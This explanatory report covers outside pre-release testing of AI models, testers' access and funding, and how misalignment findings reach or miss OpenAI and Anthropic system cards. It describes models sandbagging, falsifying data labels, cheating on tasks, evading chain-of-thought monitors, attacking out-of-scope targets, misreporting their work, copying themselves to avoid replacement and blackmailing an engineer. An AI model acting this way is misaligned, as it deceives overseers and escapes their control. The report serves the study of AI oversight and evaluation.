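# Outside testing of AI models before release, and why misalignment findings appear in some system cards and not others

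## Outside testers, system cards and the access developers give

A system card is the safety report that an AI developer publishes with a new model. It typically covers what the model can do, how the developer tested it for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, and what safeguards it has. Some companies call a similar document a model card or a safety framework report, and "system card" here includes those too. Anthropic's recent *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Opus 5, for example, opens with a summary of Anthropic's tests before release and reports "no new concerning alignment properties", meaning no new signs that the model acts against the intentions of the people who build or use it.

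Developers do most of this testing themselves. Some also give outside testers, such as Apollo Research, METR or a government institute, access to the model before its public release, and the testers' findings may then appear in the system card. Other developers grant no early access, grant it only for risks such as hacking and biological weapons, or publish little of what the testers found. One company's card may therefore describe a model that deceived its testers while a rival's card does not mention deception. The rival's model may have behaved well, but it is also possible that nobody outside the company looked for deception, or that somebody found it and the finding was not published.

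### What a test for scheming looks like

A misalignment finding is a reported test result where a model acts against what its developers or users intend. An invented example shows the main kinds. A tester places a model in a simulated company and asks it to repair the program staff use to monitor AI systems. The model was told earlier to cut the company's emissions at any cost, but management has since changed its mind. The tester has also left a memo among the files about the staff's plan to use the repaired program to stop the model from putting emissions ahead of profit.

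A model that plants a fault in the monitor commits sabotage, which means deliberately damaging work someone asked it to do. If it does so covertly, as part of a plan to keep pursuing the goal that management has dropped, it is scheming. If, according to the memo, staff will also retrain any model that does too well in a programming exam, a model that fails on purpose is sandbagging, or deliberately scoring below its ability. A model that notices the company looks artificial, and writes in its chain of thought (the reasoning text it produces before it answers or acts) that this is probably a test, is showing evaluation awareness.

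When Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, it put the model in situations where goals conflicted and looked for attempts to switch off oversight, copy itself elsewhere, manipulate data, or deny its actions when questioned afterwards. According to Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, o1 did use scheming as a strategy. How much this shows depends on the set-up. In a study of six models that Apollo published in December 2024, several schemed when the testers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal, which is better evidence of capability (what a model is able to do) than of propensity (what it tends to do). Some tests instruct the model to sabotage, so a high score on them measures only skill.

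Evaluation awareness makes good results hard to trust. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* explains that a model that can both deceive and recognise tests might look harmless in all of them and behave differently after release.

### The testers and their funding

Apollo Research, which started in 2023, concentrates on scheming, sabotage and deception. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for fair market value for its work, refuses work where payment depends on the outcome, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer away from that developer's evaluation. In January 2026 it announced that it was leaving its non-profit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission (Apollo Research, 2026). Investors have since funded a product arm, which is building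 tools to monitor AI coding agents. Its first intended customers are companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents, and some of them could be developers whose models Apollo tests. The published rules bar outside grants and investments from such developers but do not mention product sales.

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit that has mostly measured what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to autonomous research. More recently it has also studied whether agents take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. Donations pay for nearly all of its work, and METR's *Updates* record commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR doesn't accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers. But the companies do give it large amounts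 of free model usage, so it depends on their goodwill for access.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* listed its 2024 priorities as chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, the ability of AI systems to act autonomously, and the strength of safeguards. DSIT (2025) budgeted £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30.

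Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), but this report uses the older abbreviation. CAISI tests models for offensive hacking and for help with developing weapons, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. It works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, and examines some of their models before release. Its budget is small. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses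 CAISI, puts the current figure at $11 million and has planned for $28 million in fiscal 2027.

Outside testers examine different things, so a developer's choice of tester affects what its system card can contain. A developer that gives early access only to CAISI has used an outside tester, but CAISI's tests of hacking skill are unlikely to reveal whether a model schemes.

### The first tests, 2023 and 2024

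Outside testing of this kind is only a few years old. In early 2023, OpenAI gave early access to GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team became METR in December 2023. The team worked with several early versions of the model but could not fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). They also did not have the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI stated these limits in the GPT-4 system card and added that a reliable judgement would require testers to fine-tune the model and test the final version.

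After some readers mistook the exercise for an audit, METR said nobody should think it had audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations, done under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to disclose its findings outside the companies, and with no formal expectation that the results would affect a release.

In 2024 AI safety commentators complained that companies were barely using outside testers. As far as was publicly known, METR had received no early access since the first half of 2023, and the only clear recent case was the British institute's limited access to a Google model. Later that year, outside testing increased somewhat. Apollo contributed to OpenAI's system cards for GPT-4o in August, o1-preview in September and o1 in December, and the British institute had by then run several tests before release.

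### From checkpoint to published paragraph

METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, summarised in June 2026 (METR, 2026), shows how an outside test now runs and where a finding can be lost.

Outside testing began with a standard non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy at this stage can hide even the existence of a test. Inside METR, staff refer to an unreleased model only by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation may see its output. METR (2026) even warns staff against confirming that they have no access to something, because outsiders could work out by elimination what they do have access to. The British institute also uses codenames. Outsiders therefore cannot count the tests that led to no publication. Apollo Research states that it ran evaluations for "all major labs" in 2025, yet its public list of system cards for that year includes only OpenAI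 and Anthropic. Either Apollo defines "major labs" very narrowly or some of that work never reached a system card.

OpenAI then gave METR access to the model through an API, which lets the tester's software send it requests. METR received the final checkpoint (a checkpoint is a version of a model saved at some point in its training). It also received a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, along with the raw chain of thought, a set-up guide and answers to a questionnaire about risk. Testers do not always get the final checkpoint. Apollo assessed an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and a near-final checkpoint of GPT-5.4 in 2026. If the developer keeps training the model after the test, it may treat the findings as out of date, and the testers will miss any fault that arises in the later training.

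The length of the testing window also limits which methods testers can use. The AI Security Institute described three tiers of effort in 2024: automated tests that take one to two weeks including checks and reporting, manual tests that take another week or two, and expert attacks or studies with human participants that can take several weeks. To save time, it drafts its methods and the format of its report before the model arrives. If the window closes after the automated tests, testers miss whatever the slower methods would have found.

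A model that cheats can also make testing harder. METR wanted to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded the cheating attempts (with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these estimates robust. The cheating was the clearest misalignment finding of the exercise, but METR found it as a by-product because it had focused on capability rather than alignment.

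The tester reports to the developer, ideally before release, and the British institute wants this done early enough for companies to act on the results. That is good for safety, though a developer that has fixed a problem may see little reason to describe it afterwards. Some findings involve national security, and in 2024 the institute was still working out how to disclose those, even to the developer.

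OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential material, and it reports that it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR cautioned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. There is no sign that OpenAI suppressed findings here, but the only protection against it was an informal understanding. Testers also withhold material for their own reasons. Apollo places every new project at its highest level of secrecy by default and redacts sensitive details. Governments can also stop their own testers from publishing. The Trump administration did this to CAISI's assessments in June 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

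The developer writes the system card at the end of the process and may reduce a long test to one paragraph. Apollo also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and summarized its result in one sentence, saying it found no evidence of "substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming" than in recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints. Readers learn that the new model did not look much worse than the others, but not how often any of them schemed. METR published its numbers in a separate post. If a tester publishes nothing itself, the public has only the developer's paragraph.

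### What access can include

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of access for outside testers: access to the model, information about it, and time.

With black-box access, testers send requests and read the outputs, but how much they can learn depends on the version they are given. An ordinary public interface has filters that block dangerous requests or answers, and a tester who cannot switch them off may measure the filters instead of the model's abilities. A "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, removes another layer that can hide an ability. Visible chain of thought is most useful for detecting sandbagging, because it can help a tester distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that fails deliberately.

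Grey-box access also lets testers fine-tune the model and see some of its internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access gives testers full access to the internals, including the activations (the numerical states inside the model as it works), and lets them set their own training objectives. Researchers have used such methods on openly available models to find harmful behaviour that they had missed by only asking the models questions.

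The background information developers give testers ranges from a list of safeguards to full internal test reports. The least informative kind is a simple assurance, as when OpenAI attested, for one earlier METR evaluation, that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. Some testers get no time before release, some get less than a week, and others get more than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems, because they lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

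They build three access levels (AL) from these elements and match each one to a standard in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, chain of thought and filters that testers can switch off | Minimal, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
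| AL2 | Grey-box, with fine-tuning and output probabilities | Substantial, such as detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box, with full access to internals | Comprehensive, such as full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the test results |

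Even the lowest level requires more time than some well-known tests have had. Apollo and the British institute had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. As for the highest level, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside tester who had tried white-box methods on a closed model as of January 2026, but they used only public information, and private arrangements may have given testers more access.

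Developers have reason to be cautious about deep access, which could help someone reconstruct parts of a model or leak ways around its safeguards. Supervising testers also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think existing precautions, such as controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and non-disclosure agreements, can largely contain these risks. But a non-disclosure agreement that makes a developer willing to share more can also let it veto what the testers publish, keeping findings from the public.

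Apollo Research now argues that testing a finished model comes too late, even with generous access. In a September 2026 blog post, it said that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught problems like the one behind that summer's cyberattack by an OpenAI model on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants testers inside the companies with the same access as employees. It sells evaluations, so it has an interest in the answer, but METR, which takes no payment from developers, had made a related point about GPT-5.6 Sol in June. If later models show fewer faults, someone will have to check that they have not just learned to evade monitoring, and METR considers that check impossible without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

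## OpenAI: regular outside tests and a final say over what the card reports

As far as the public record shows, OpenAI has let outsiders test its models for scheming more often than any other developer. In August 2026, Apollo Research's list of system cards that include its results had 16 entries: 12 for OpenAI releases, three for Anthropic's and one for Meta's. That is to OpenAI's credit, but it also gives its models the most chances to get bad results. OpenAI also decides what its cards report about the tests.

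### From o1 to GPT-5.6 Sol

The next few releases were compared with o1, which had used scheming as a strategy in the December 2024 result. In February 2025 Apollo Research gave GPT-4.5 six tests of reasoning about scheming and judged its risk lower than o1's. In April o3 and o4-mini also scored below o1, although they still sandbagged and sabotaged tasks when that helped their goals. Apollo ran 26 evaluations on GPT-5 in August and found that it deceived in some scenarios and regularly reasoned about what the tests were for. In November the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data, pretended to have finished its work, broke rules or denied what it had done, but Apollo still thought it was probably incapable of causing a catastrophe through scheming.

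From December 2025, Apollo Research mostly reported comparisons with earlier models. It found GPT-5.2 broadly comparable to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and other recent models. In March 2026 it found low rates of covert deception, sandbagging and sabotage in GPT-5.4, similar to those of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2. In April it found no evidence that GPT-5.5 carried a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than models such as GPT-5.4, and in July it reached almost the same conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol. The exception was GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026, which scored almost perfectly and beat the human baselines on tests of its capability, rather than its propensity, to sabotage AI research.

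These comparisons can miss slow change, since each new model could be slightly worse than the last without being "substantially" worse. Apollo's tests also changed, from 14 tasks for o1-preview to 26 evaluations for GPT-5 and six environments for GPT-6 Astra, so even a full set of misbehaviour rates would not be directly comparable across models.

### Three days with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own tests, but the alignment section also includes results from Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute.

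Apollo had three days with a near-final version of the model. For two of those days, it could run large numbers of tests on a checkpoint with visible chain of thought. It used six simulated environments to look for strategic deception and sabotage, including cases where a model hides or misstates something its users or developers would want to know.

OpenAI gives rates of misbehaviour for only one of the six, a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs (0.17%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or failed to correct them.

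That is about a 200-fold drop, far too large to be chance even with only 100 runs for Sol. Apollo also ran a control version of the task 20,000 times, with a prompt explaining how inaccurate data would harm welfare, and Astra falsified nothing. Without the explanation, Apollo would have expected about 34 cases, so the explanation clearly changed what Astra did. Perhaps Astra falsifies labels when it believes this serves a good cause, and stops when it learns otherwise. But the results would be the same if Astra simply took more care after a warning, and readers cannot tell from the published paragraph which is right.

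Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests are not substantial evidence about whether Astra is aligned or misaligned, because the testing period was short and Astra often said in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. It did so in 41.1% of samples at the "xhigh" setting, which makes the model reason at length before it answers, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at "xhigh". Apollo could not make the comparison with Sol because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought.

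The 41.1% counts only awareness that Astra put into words, and other results in OpenAI's card suggest that Astra has less need than earlier models to write out its thoughts. UK AISI estimated that without written reasoning, Astra has a 50% chance of solving a mathematics problem that takes a person 30.9 minutes. The equivalent for Sol is 3.6 minutes, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Astra also followed instructions about the form of its chain of thought in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. In one test, OpenAI told each model to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's.

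Astra evaded the monitor on OpenAI's instructions, so none of this shows that it hid anything from Apollo. But Apollo relies on the chain of thought to find out why a model behaved as it did, and a reader can learn less from Astra's chain of thought than they would have from Sol's.

### Attacks in the British institute's simulation

UK AISI based a new test on recent incidents in which AI models had attacked real open-source software projects. The test gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the tools and the outside world, so no real system was at risk.

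According to OpenAI's card, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the rules did not mention internet access. When UK AISI rewrote the rules to exclude it more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. In a separate test set in a simulated AI company, UK AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted and very few of it refusing to help with such research.

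Unclear rules therefore account for most of the attacks, but they are a poor excuse. In a subset of runs that were especially likely to lead to attacks, Astra always considered what was in scope in its chain of thought, and it often went ahead anyway. It also frequently asked for permission, received an automated reply, and sometimes carried on even though it had recognised the reply as automated.

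Astra often suspected that the setting was a simulation, which complicates this result differently from Apollo's. A model that thinks it is being tested for honesty may behave better than usual, but a model that thinks its targets are fake may see no harm in attacking them. If Astra attacks only when it correctly judges a target to be simulated, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. UK AISI did not dismiss the result on those grounds, because in earlier incidents other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted. It was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out.

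The card has no figures from this test for earlier models, but UK AISI later published some. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they depend on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, though Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that GPT-5.5 went through a smaller set of tests. Neither article explains why 29.2% is so much higher than the card's 12%. UK AISI may have added runs or counted differently. UK AISI had switched off OpenAI's filters for blocking such activity, so the figures describe the model, not the product customers use.

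The table compares Astra and Sol on tests by all three organisations. Help Net Security reported the supply-chain figures, and the rest come from OpenAI's card. Each row has its own set-up, so results are comparable only within a row.

| What the model did | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automated reviewer | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or an access barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
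| Attacked planted, out-of-bounds targets during very hard hacking tasks | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in a simulated workplace, without instructions on when to ask for approval | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsified data labels | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack | UK AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra did better on everything except UK AISI's test. That exception is awkward for OpenAI because its own test with planted targets is very similar. In both, a model is stuck on a hacking task and could attack something it has no permission to touch. OpenAI did not train Astra on the planted-target test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks, and this may have improved Astra's behaviour in one test but not the other. Astra is also much better at hacking than the older models, which may explain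 part of the result because the table counts only completed attacks. Skill probably isn't the whole explanation, because UK AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models.

Critics on the forum LessWrong drew harsher conclusions. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* treats the outside results as strong evidence of misalignment, and argues that OpenAI has trained away particular faults without fixing whatever causes them. In support, it claims that minor misbehaviour was almost as common in Astra as in Sol. But OpenAI's card reports that the company's monitor flagged minor misbehaviour in 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol. The uneven results fit the essay's theory, but they would also fit a model that has improved more in some situations than in others. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* suggests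 that some of the apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign.

OpenAI's best reply is a test built from 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. OpenAI had both Astra and Sol produce the next step in each task, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra voiced evaluation awareness more often here too (9.6% of tasks against 2.8%), but the gap in flags remained when OpenAI excluded every task where either model had done so. But OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, and it reports in the same card that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour.

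Six days after the release, OpenAI added a statement to the card's alignment section that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable. OpenAI's shorter *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra is better aligned than Sol but does not mention Apollo or UK AISI.

### How Sol passed in July

At first sight, the 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to square with Apollo's reassuring summary of the same model in July.

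The two findings are compatible. Apollo's July conclusion was about catastrophe, and false labels in a simulated welfare study are much less serious. The conclusion also compared Sol with its predecessor, GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 falsifies labels about as often, Sol is no worse on this task, but OpenAI's card has no GPT-5.5 figure to compare. The card also does not date the Sol runs, so Apollo may not have used the welfare task in July.

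Still, someone who read the July summary as a sign that Sol was honest would have been badly wrong about at least one setting. A clean result depends on whether the testers tried the situation where the model misbehaves, how bad the behaviour must be before they mention it, and what they could see. Apollo did not have access to the raw chain of thought when it tested Astra. OpenAI had given METR that access for Sol, so withholding it from Apollo was presumably OpenAI's choice and not a technical limit. It is unclear from the card whether Apollo also lacked access in July.

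OpenAI published the 36% figure in the card for Sol's successor, beside a much better figure for the new model. It did the same with the 55.4% from the planted-target test it built after the Hugging Face attack. This may be only because new tests arrive after a model's release. But it means that a model's faults may not become public until a replacement is ready, and that the newest model will usually look better than its predecessor does in hindsight.

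### How much time testers get

Three days is far less than the 20-business-day minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend. Apollo still ran the welfare task 30,000 times, so it did not lack computing power. But automated tests like this are quick to repeat once they exist, and three days leave little time to investigate an odd result.

UK AISI also ran short of time. OpenAI's card does not state how many days the institute had, but says that limited time made its analysis of whether monitors could catch Astra misbehaving less deep. The institute tested how well Astra could reason without writing anything down and how well it could control what it did write. It did not complete the tests of Astra working as an agent, which would have helped show whether those abilities let Astra evade a monitor in practice.

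Like OpenAI, other developers give outside testers little time. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, surveyed developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety. The longest continuous access that any company reported giving an outside tester was "more than two weeks". No company chose the longer options on the form, "more than three weeks" and "more than five weeks".

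Not every tester examines every OpenAI release. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but did not evaluate it directly. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR was short of capacity and prioritized a joint pilot, a longer assessment of the risks from automated AI research and loss of control that METR would repeat at regular intervals. That might serve safety better than a rushed test of each model, but the GPT-5.5 card does not include METR's view.

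A test before public release can also come late because employees may already be using the model. The institute's reviewers urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before widespread use begins. For Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it, followed by a period of restricted use. These are OpenAI's own tests, and the card does not report whether Apollo's three days of testing came before or after them.

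### Who decides what gets published

OpenAI set out its publication terms in the same survey for the Future of Life Institute. Anyone who tests a model independently after its release may publish without OpenAI's approval. Results from before the release are covered by a non-disclosure agreement, and testers need approval to publish them. For the system card, OpenAI prints excerpts from the tester's report or writes its own summary, which the tester can check for factual errors. But OpenAI keeps "the final say for what content goes in System Cards", so a tester cannot require it to include a finding.

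OpenAI's main reason is to protect confidential information. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, it saw prototype safeguards, the design of OpenAI's monitoring system and the company's internal policy on biological content, all of which could help an attacker. OpenAI adds that some testers prefer to keep their full findings private, as with some of the government testing by CAISI and UK AISI. It also points out that METR, UK AISI and SecureBio, a non-profit that tests for biological risks, have published their own work.

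This is a good reason to let OpenAI redact technical details, but a much weaker reason to let it decide whether a card mentions that a model deceived its testers, since that information would rarely help an attacker. The Future of Life Institute had listed an alternative in its survey, in which a company commits in advance to publishing an independently written report without redactions. None of the developers that answered the question, including OpenAI, had done this.

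There is no sign that OpenAI has used its final say to hide the worst results. The Astra card includes Apollo's warning that its own results prove little, and an unflattering account of the simulated attacks. OpenAI's influence is more likely to show in how much detail each result gets. The card gives separate results for three sets of tests by Irregular, a company that tests hacking ability. On the largest, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. The card also includes scores from SecureBio on half a dozen biology tests. Gray Swan, which tests whether hidden instructions in web pages or files can hijack a model, estimates that such attacks succeed within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time on Astra, down from 27.0% on Sol. Apollo used six environments, but its work gets two paragraphs, with misbehaviour rates for only one environment. The lack of a comparison between Astra and Sol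 in UK AISI's section is more serious because those figures would have contradicted OpenAI's headline, though UK AISI may not have had them ready by 3 September.

Money could also make testers cautious. In the survey, OpenAI listed CAISI, UK AISI and METR as having no financial ties to the company and no material commercial dependence on it. It listed Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio under neither heading. Apollo was also OpenAI's research partner in a 2025 study of scheming in several model families. OpenAI gives all its testers free model usage, which it does not regard as a financial incentive. Apollo's bluntness about Astra suggests that it does not simply write what its client wants to read. But a tester that depends on OpenAI for income and future access has little to gain from publicly disputing one missing sentence.

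### The model OpenAI shelved, and the one it released

A model that fails its safety tests may never get a system card. In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, based on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling users accurately what it had done. In internal tests, it sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when doing so was unsafe, or misreported its actions. It had become less "lazy" about difficult tasks, and OpenAI was struggling to make a model persistent without making it overstep.

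OpenAI deserves credit for withholding the model and explaining why. But neither Mint nor Eastern Eye gives any rates from the tests or mentions a published report on them, and the only outside results they describe are UK AISI's for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The cards are therefore a skewed sample, because they cover the models that OpenAI considered safe enough to sell. A researcher who used them to study how often OpenAI's training produces a deceptive model would miss one of the most informative cases. OpenAI did release the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the next version with it.

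GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's summary of its card. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. That resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, though the summary does not show how the two compare. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Apollo had already concluded that GPT-6 Astra's low rates meant little because the model was so aware of being tested, so similar scores from an even more aware model should be trusted even less.

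Outside groups again tested the model. UK AISI and Irregular tested its hacking ability, while SecureBio and Sequitur Research tested its knowledge of biology. Sequitur found large improvements over GPT-6 Astra, whereas OpenAI's own biology tests had found very little progress. thezvi suspects that the model noticed some of the tests and sandbagged. That is speculation, and tests that measure different skills could easily disagree without any sandbagging. But OpenAI can't easily rule it out, since it conceded in the GPT-6 Astra card that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably.

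## Anthropic: Apollo's finding on Claude Opus 4 and its refusal to assess Opus 4.6

Apollo appears in three of Anthropic's system cards. In the first, from May 2025, Apollo advised against deploying the version of Claude Opus 4 it had tested, a harsher judgment than any in its published summaries for OpenAI. In the third, it declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's cards also contain long alignment sections based on the company's own tests, which are the source of some of the best-known stories about Claude, including the one about blackmail.

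### Apollo's tests of an early Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo to look for blind spots in its own assessment of Opus 4, and gave it an early snapshot of the model. Most of the tests followed Apollo's earlier studies of scheming. In these tests, the model receives a goal and then finds information showing that the goal conflicts with what the people in charge want.

Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) describes three versions of these tests. With a "strong goal nudge", the prompt gives the model a goal, such as promoting renewable energy, and adds that nothing else matters. With no nudge, the prompt only states the goal. One test, for sandbagging, also has a version with no goal at all. Apollo considers that version its only clean measure of propensity, because the other prompts supply part of the motive.

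The snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model Apollo had studied before. In the most extreme run, it worked for a fictional farming company and tried to keep an animal welfare strategy in place after the model itself was replaced. It drew up a "legally binding" ten-year commitment, listed regulators and shareholders as having approved it, and invented $5 billion in penalties for reversing it. It also drafted a false press release, hid copies of a model file and wrote scripts to restore its files if anyone deleted them. The scripts contained errors and would probably have failed even in the simulation. Apollo's summary in the system card mentions attempts to write "self-propagating worms", but the transcript it later published to illustrate that summary contains what Apollo more mildly calls "small self-restoring scripts".

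Both the snapshot and the released Opus 4 left notes for later copies of themselves, and Apollo's published example comes from the released model. In a simulated content moderation job, Opus 4 copied itself over the system due to replace it and checked the file size to confirm the copy had worked. It then left a policy memo for the "new" model, which, as it noted in its reasoning, was still itself. Apollo did not find this note worrying on its own.

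The snapshot sometimes kept up its deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions, and it could sandbag when it learned that a high score would lead to its withdrawal. But it was less capable of sabotaging other AI models than two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, and Apollo did not think it was able to cause a catastrophe. Apollo still advised against deploying it "either internally or externally", because it deceived so often when deception was useful.

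### What Anthropic changed and what the retest showed

Anthropic did not dispute the findings. Its own staff had seen much the same behaviour in this snapshot, and it called the increase over Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning". It attributed most of the problem to the snapshot following harmful instructions in system prompts far too readily. Early candidates would even plan terrorist attacks when prompted to. Anthropic had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training, so it put the data back and made several rounds of further changes. It also pointed out that, in most of its prompts, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and that company names like "SocialMedia Co." looked artificial.

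But Anthropic released Opus 4 without running Apollo's tests on the final version. Based on similar scenarios of its own, it estimated that the model's behaviour was now "roughly in line with other deployed models". The detailed account available to customers described an earlier version that they would never use.

Apollo Research published the missing comparison four weeks later, with Anthropic's permission to include the snapshot. The comparison pooled results from seven tasks. Without the nudge, the released Opus 4 schemed about half as often as the snapshot, a statistically significant drop, but still more often than any Sonnet model. With the strong nudge, the overall rate did not change significantly, as the released model schemed less on four tasks and more on three.

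This only partly fits Anthropic's diagnosis. If the snapshot schemed mainly because it obeyed system prompts too readily, the fix should have helped most with the most forceful prompts, and it did not. An order to put renewable energy above everything else is perhaps not obviously harmful, so training a model to resist harmful instructions may have little effect on how it responds to that order.

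Apollo gave its advice without knowing how Anthropic had trained the model or which safeguards would accompany it, and in June it was still unsure whether it had been too cautious. It now describes the advice as a "soft recommendation" to hold this checkpoint back for more investigation and safety training. When Apollo wrote that the snapshot deceived more than any other frontier model, it had not yet tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tests also mix capability with propensity, so a higher score may partly reflect a more capable model.

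### How a finding about a snapshot became a story about Claude

The same system card reports that the finished Opus 4 attempted blackmail in one of Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic made the model an assistant at a fictional company and let it read emails suggesting that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails said the replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

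The press reported the two findings together. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) attributes Apollo's result to an early version in the article text, but the headline refers only to the "new AI model". Fortune (2025) also mentioned the early version. Neither outlet got the facts wrong, but a reader who remembers only that Claude deceives and blackmails has combined findings from two organisations about two versions of the model.

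Fortune added that Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for model cards that were late or missing. When a company publishes no card, reporters have nothing comparable to write about. Anthropic later tested other developers' models in the same kind of scenario. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that all the frontier models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were surprisingly likely to blackmail. News coverage of blackmail focused on Claude partly because Anthropic tested its own model and published the result with the launch.

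### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

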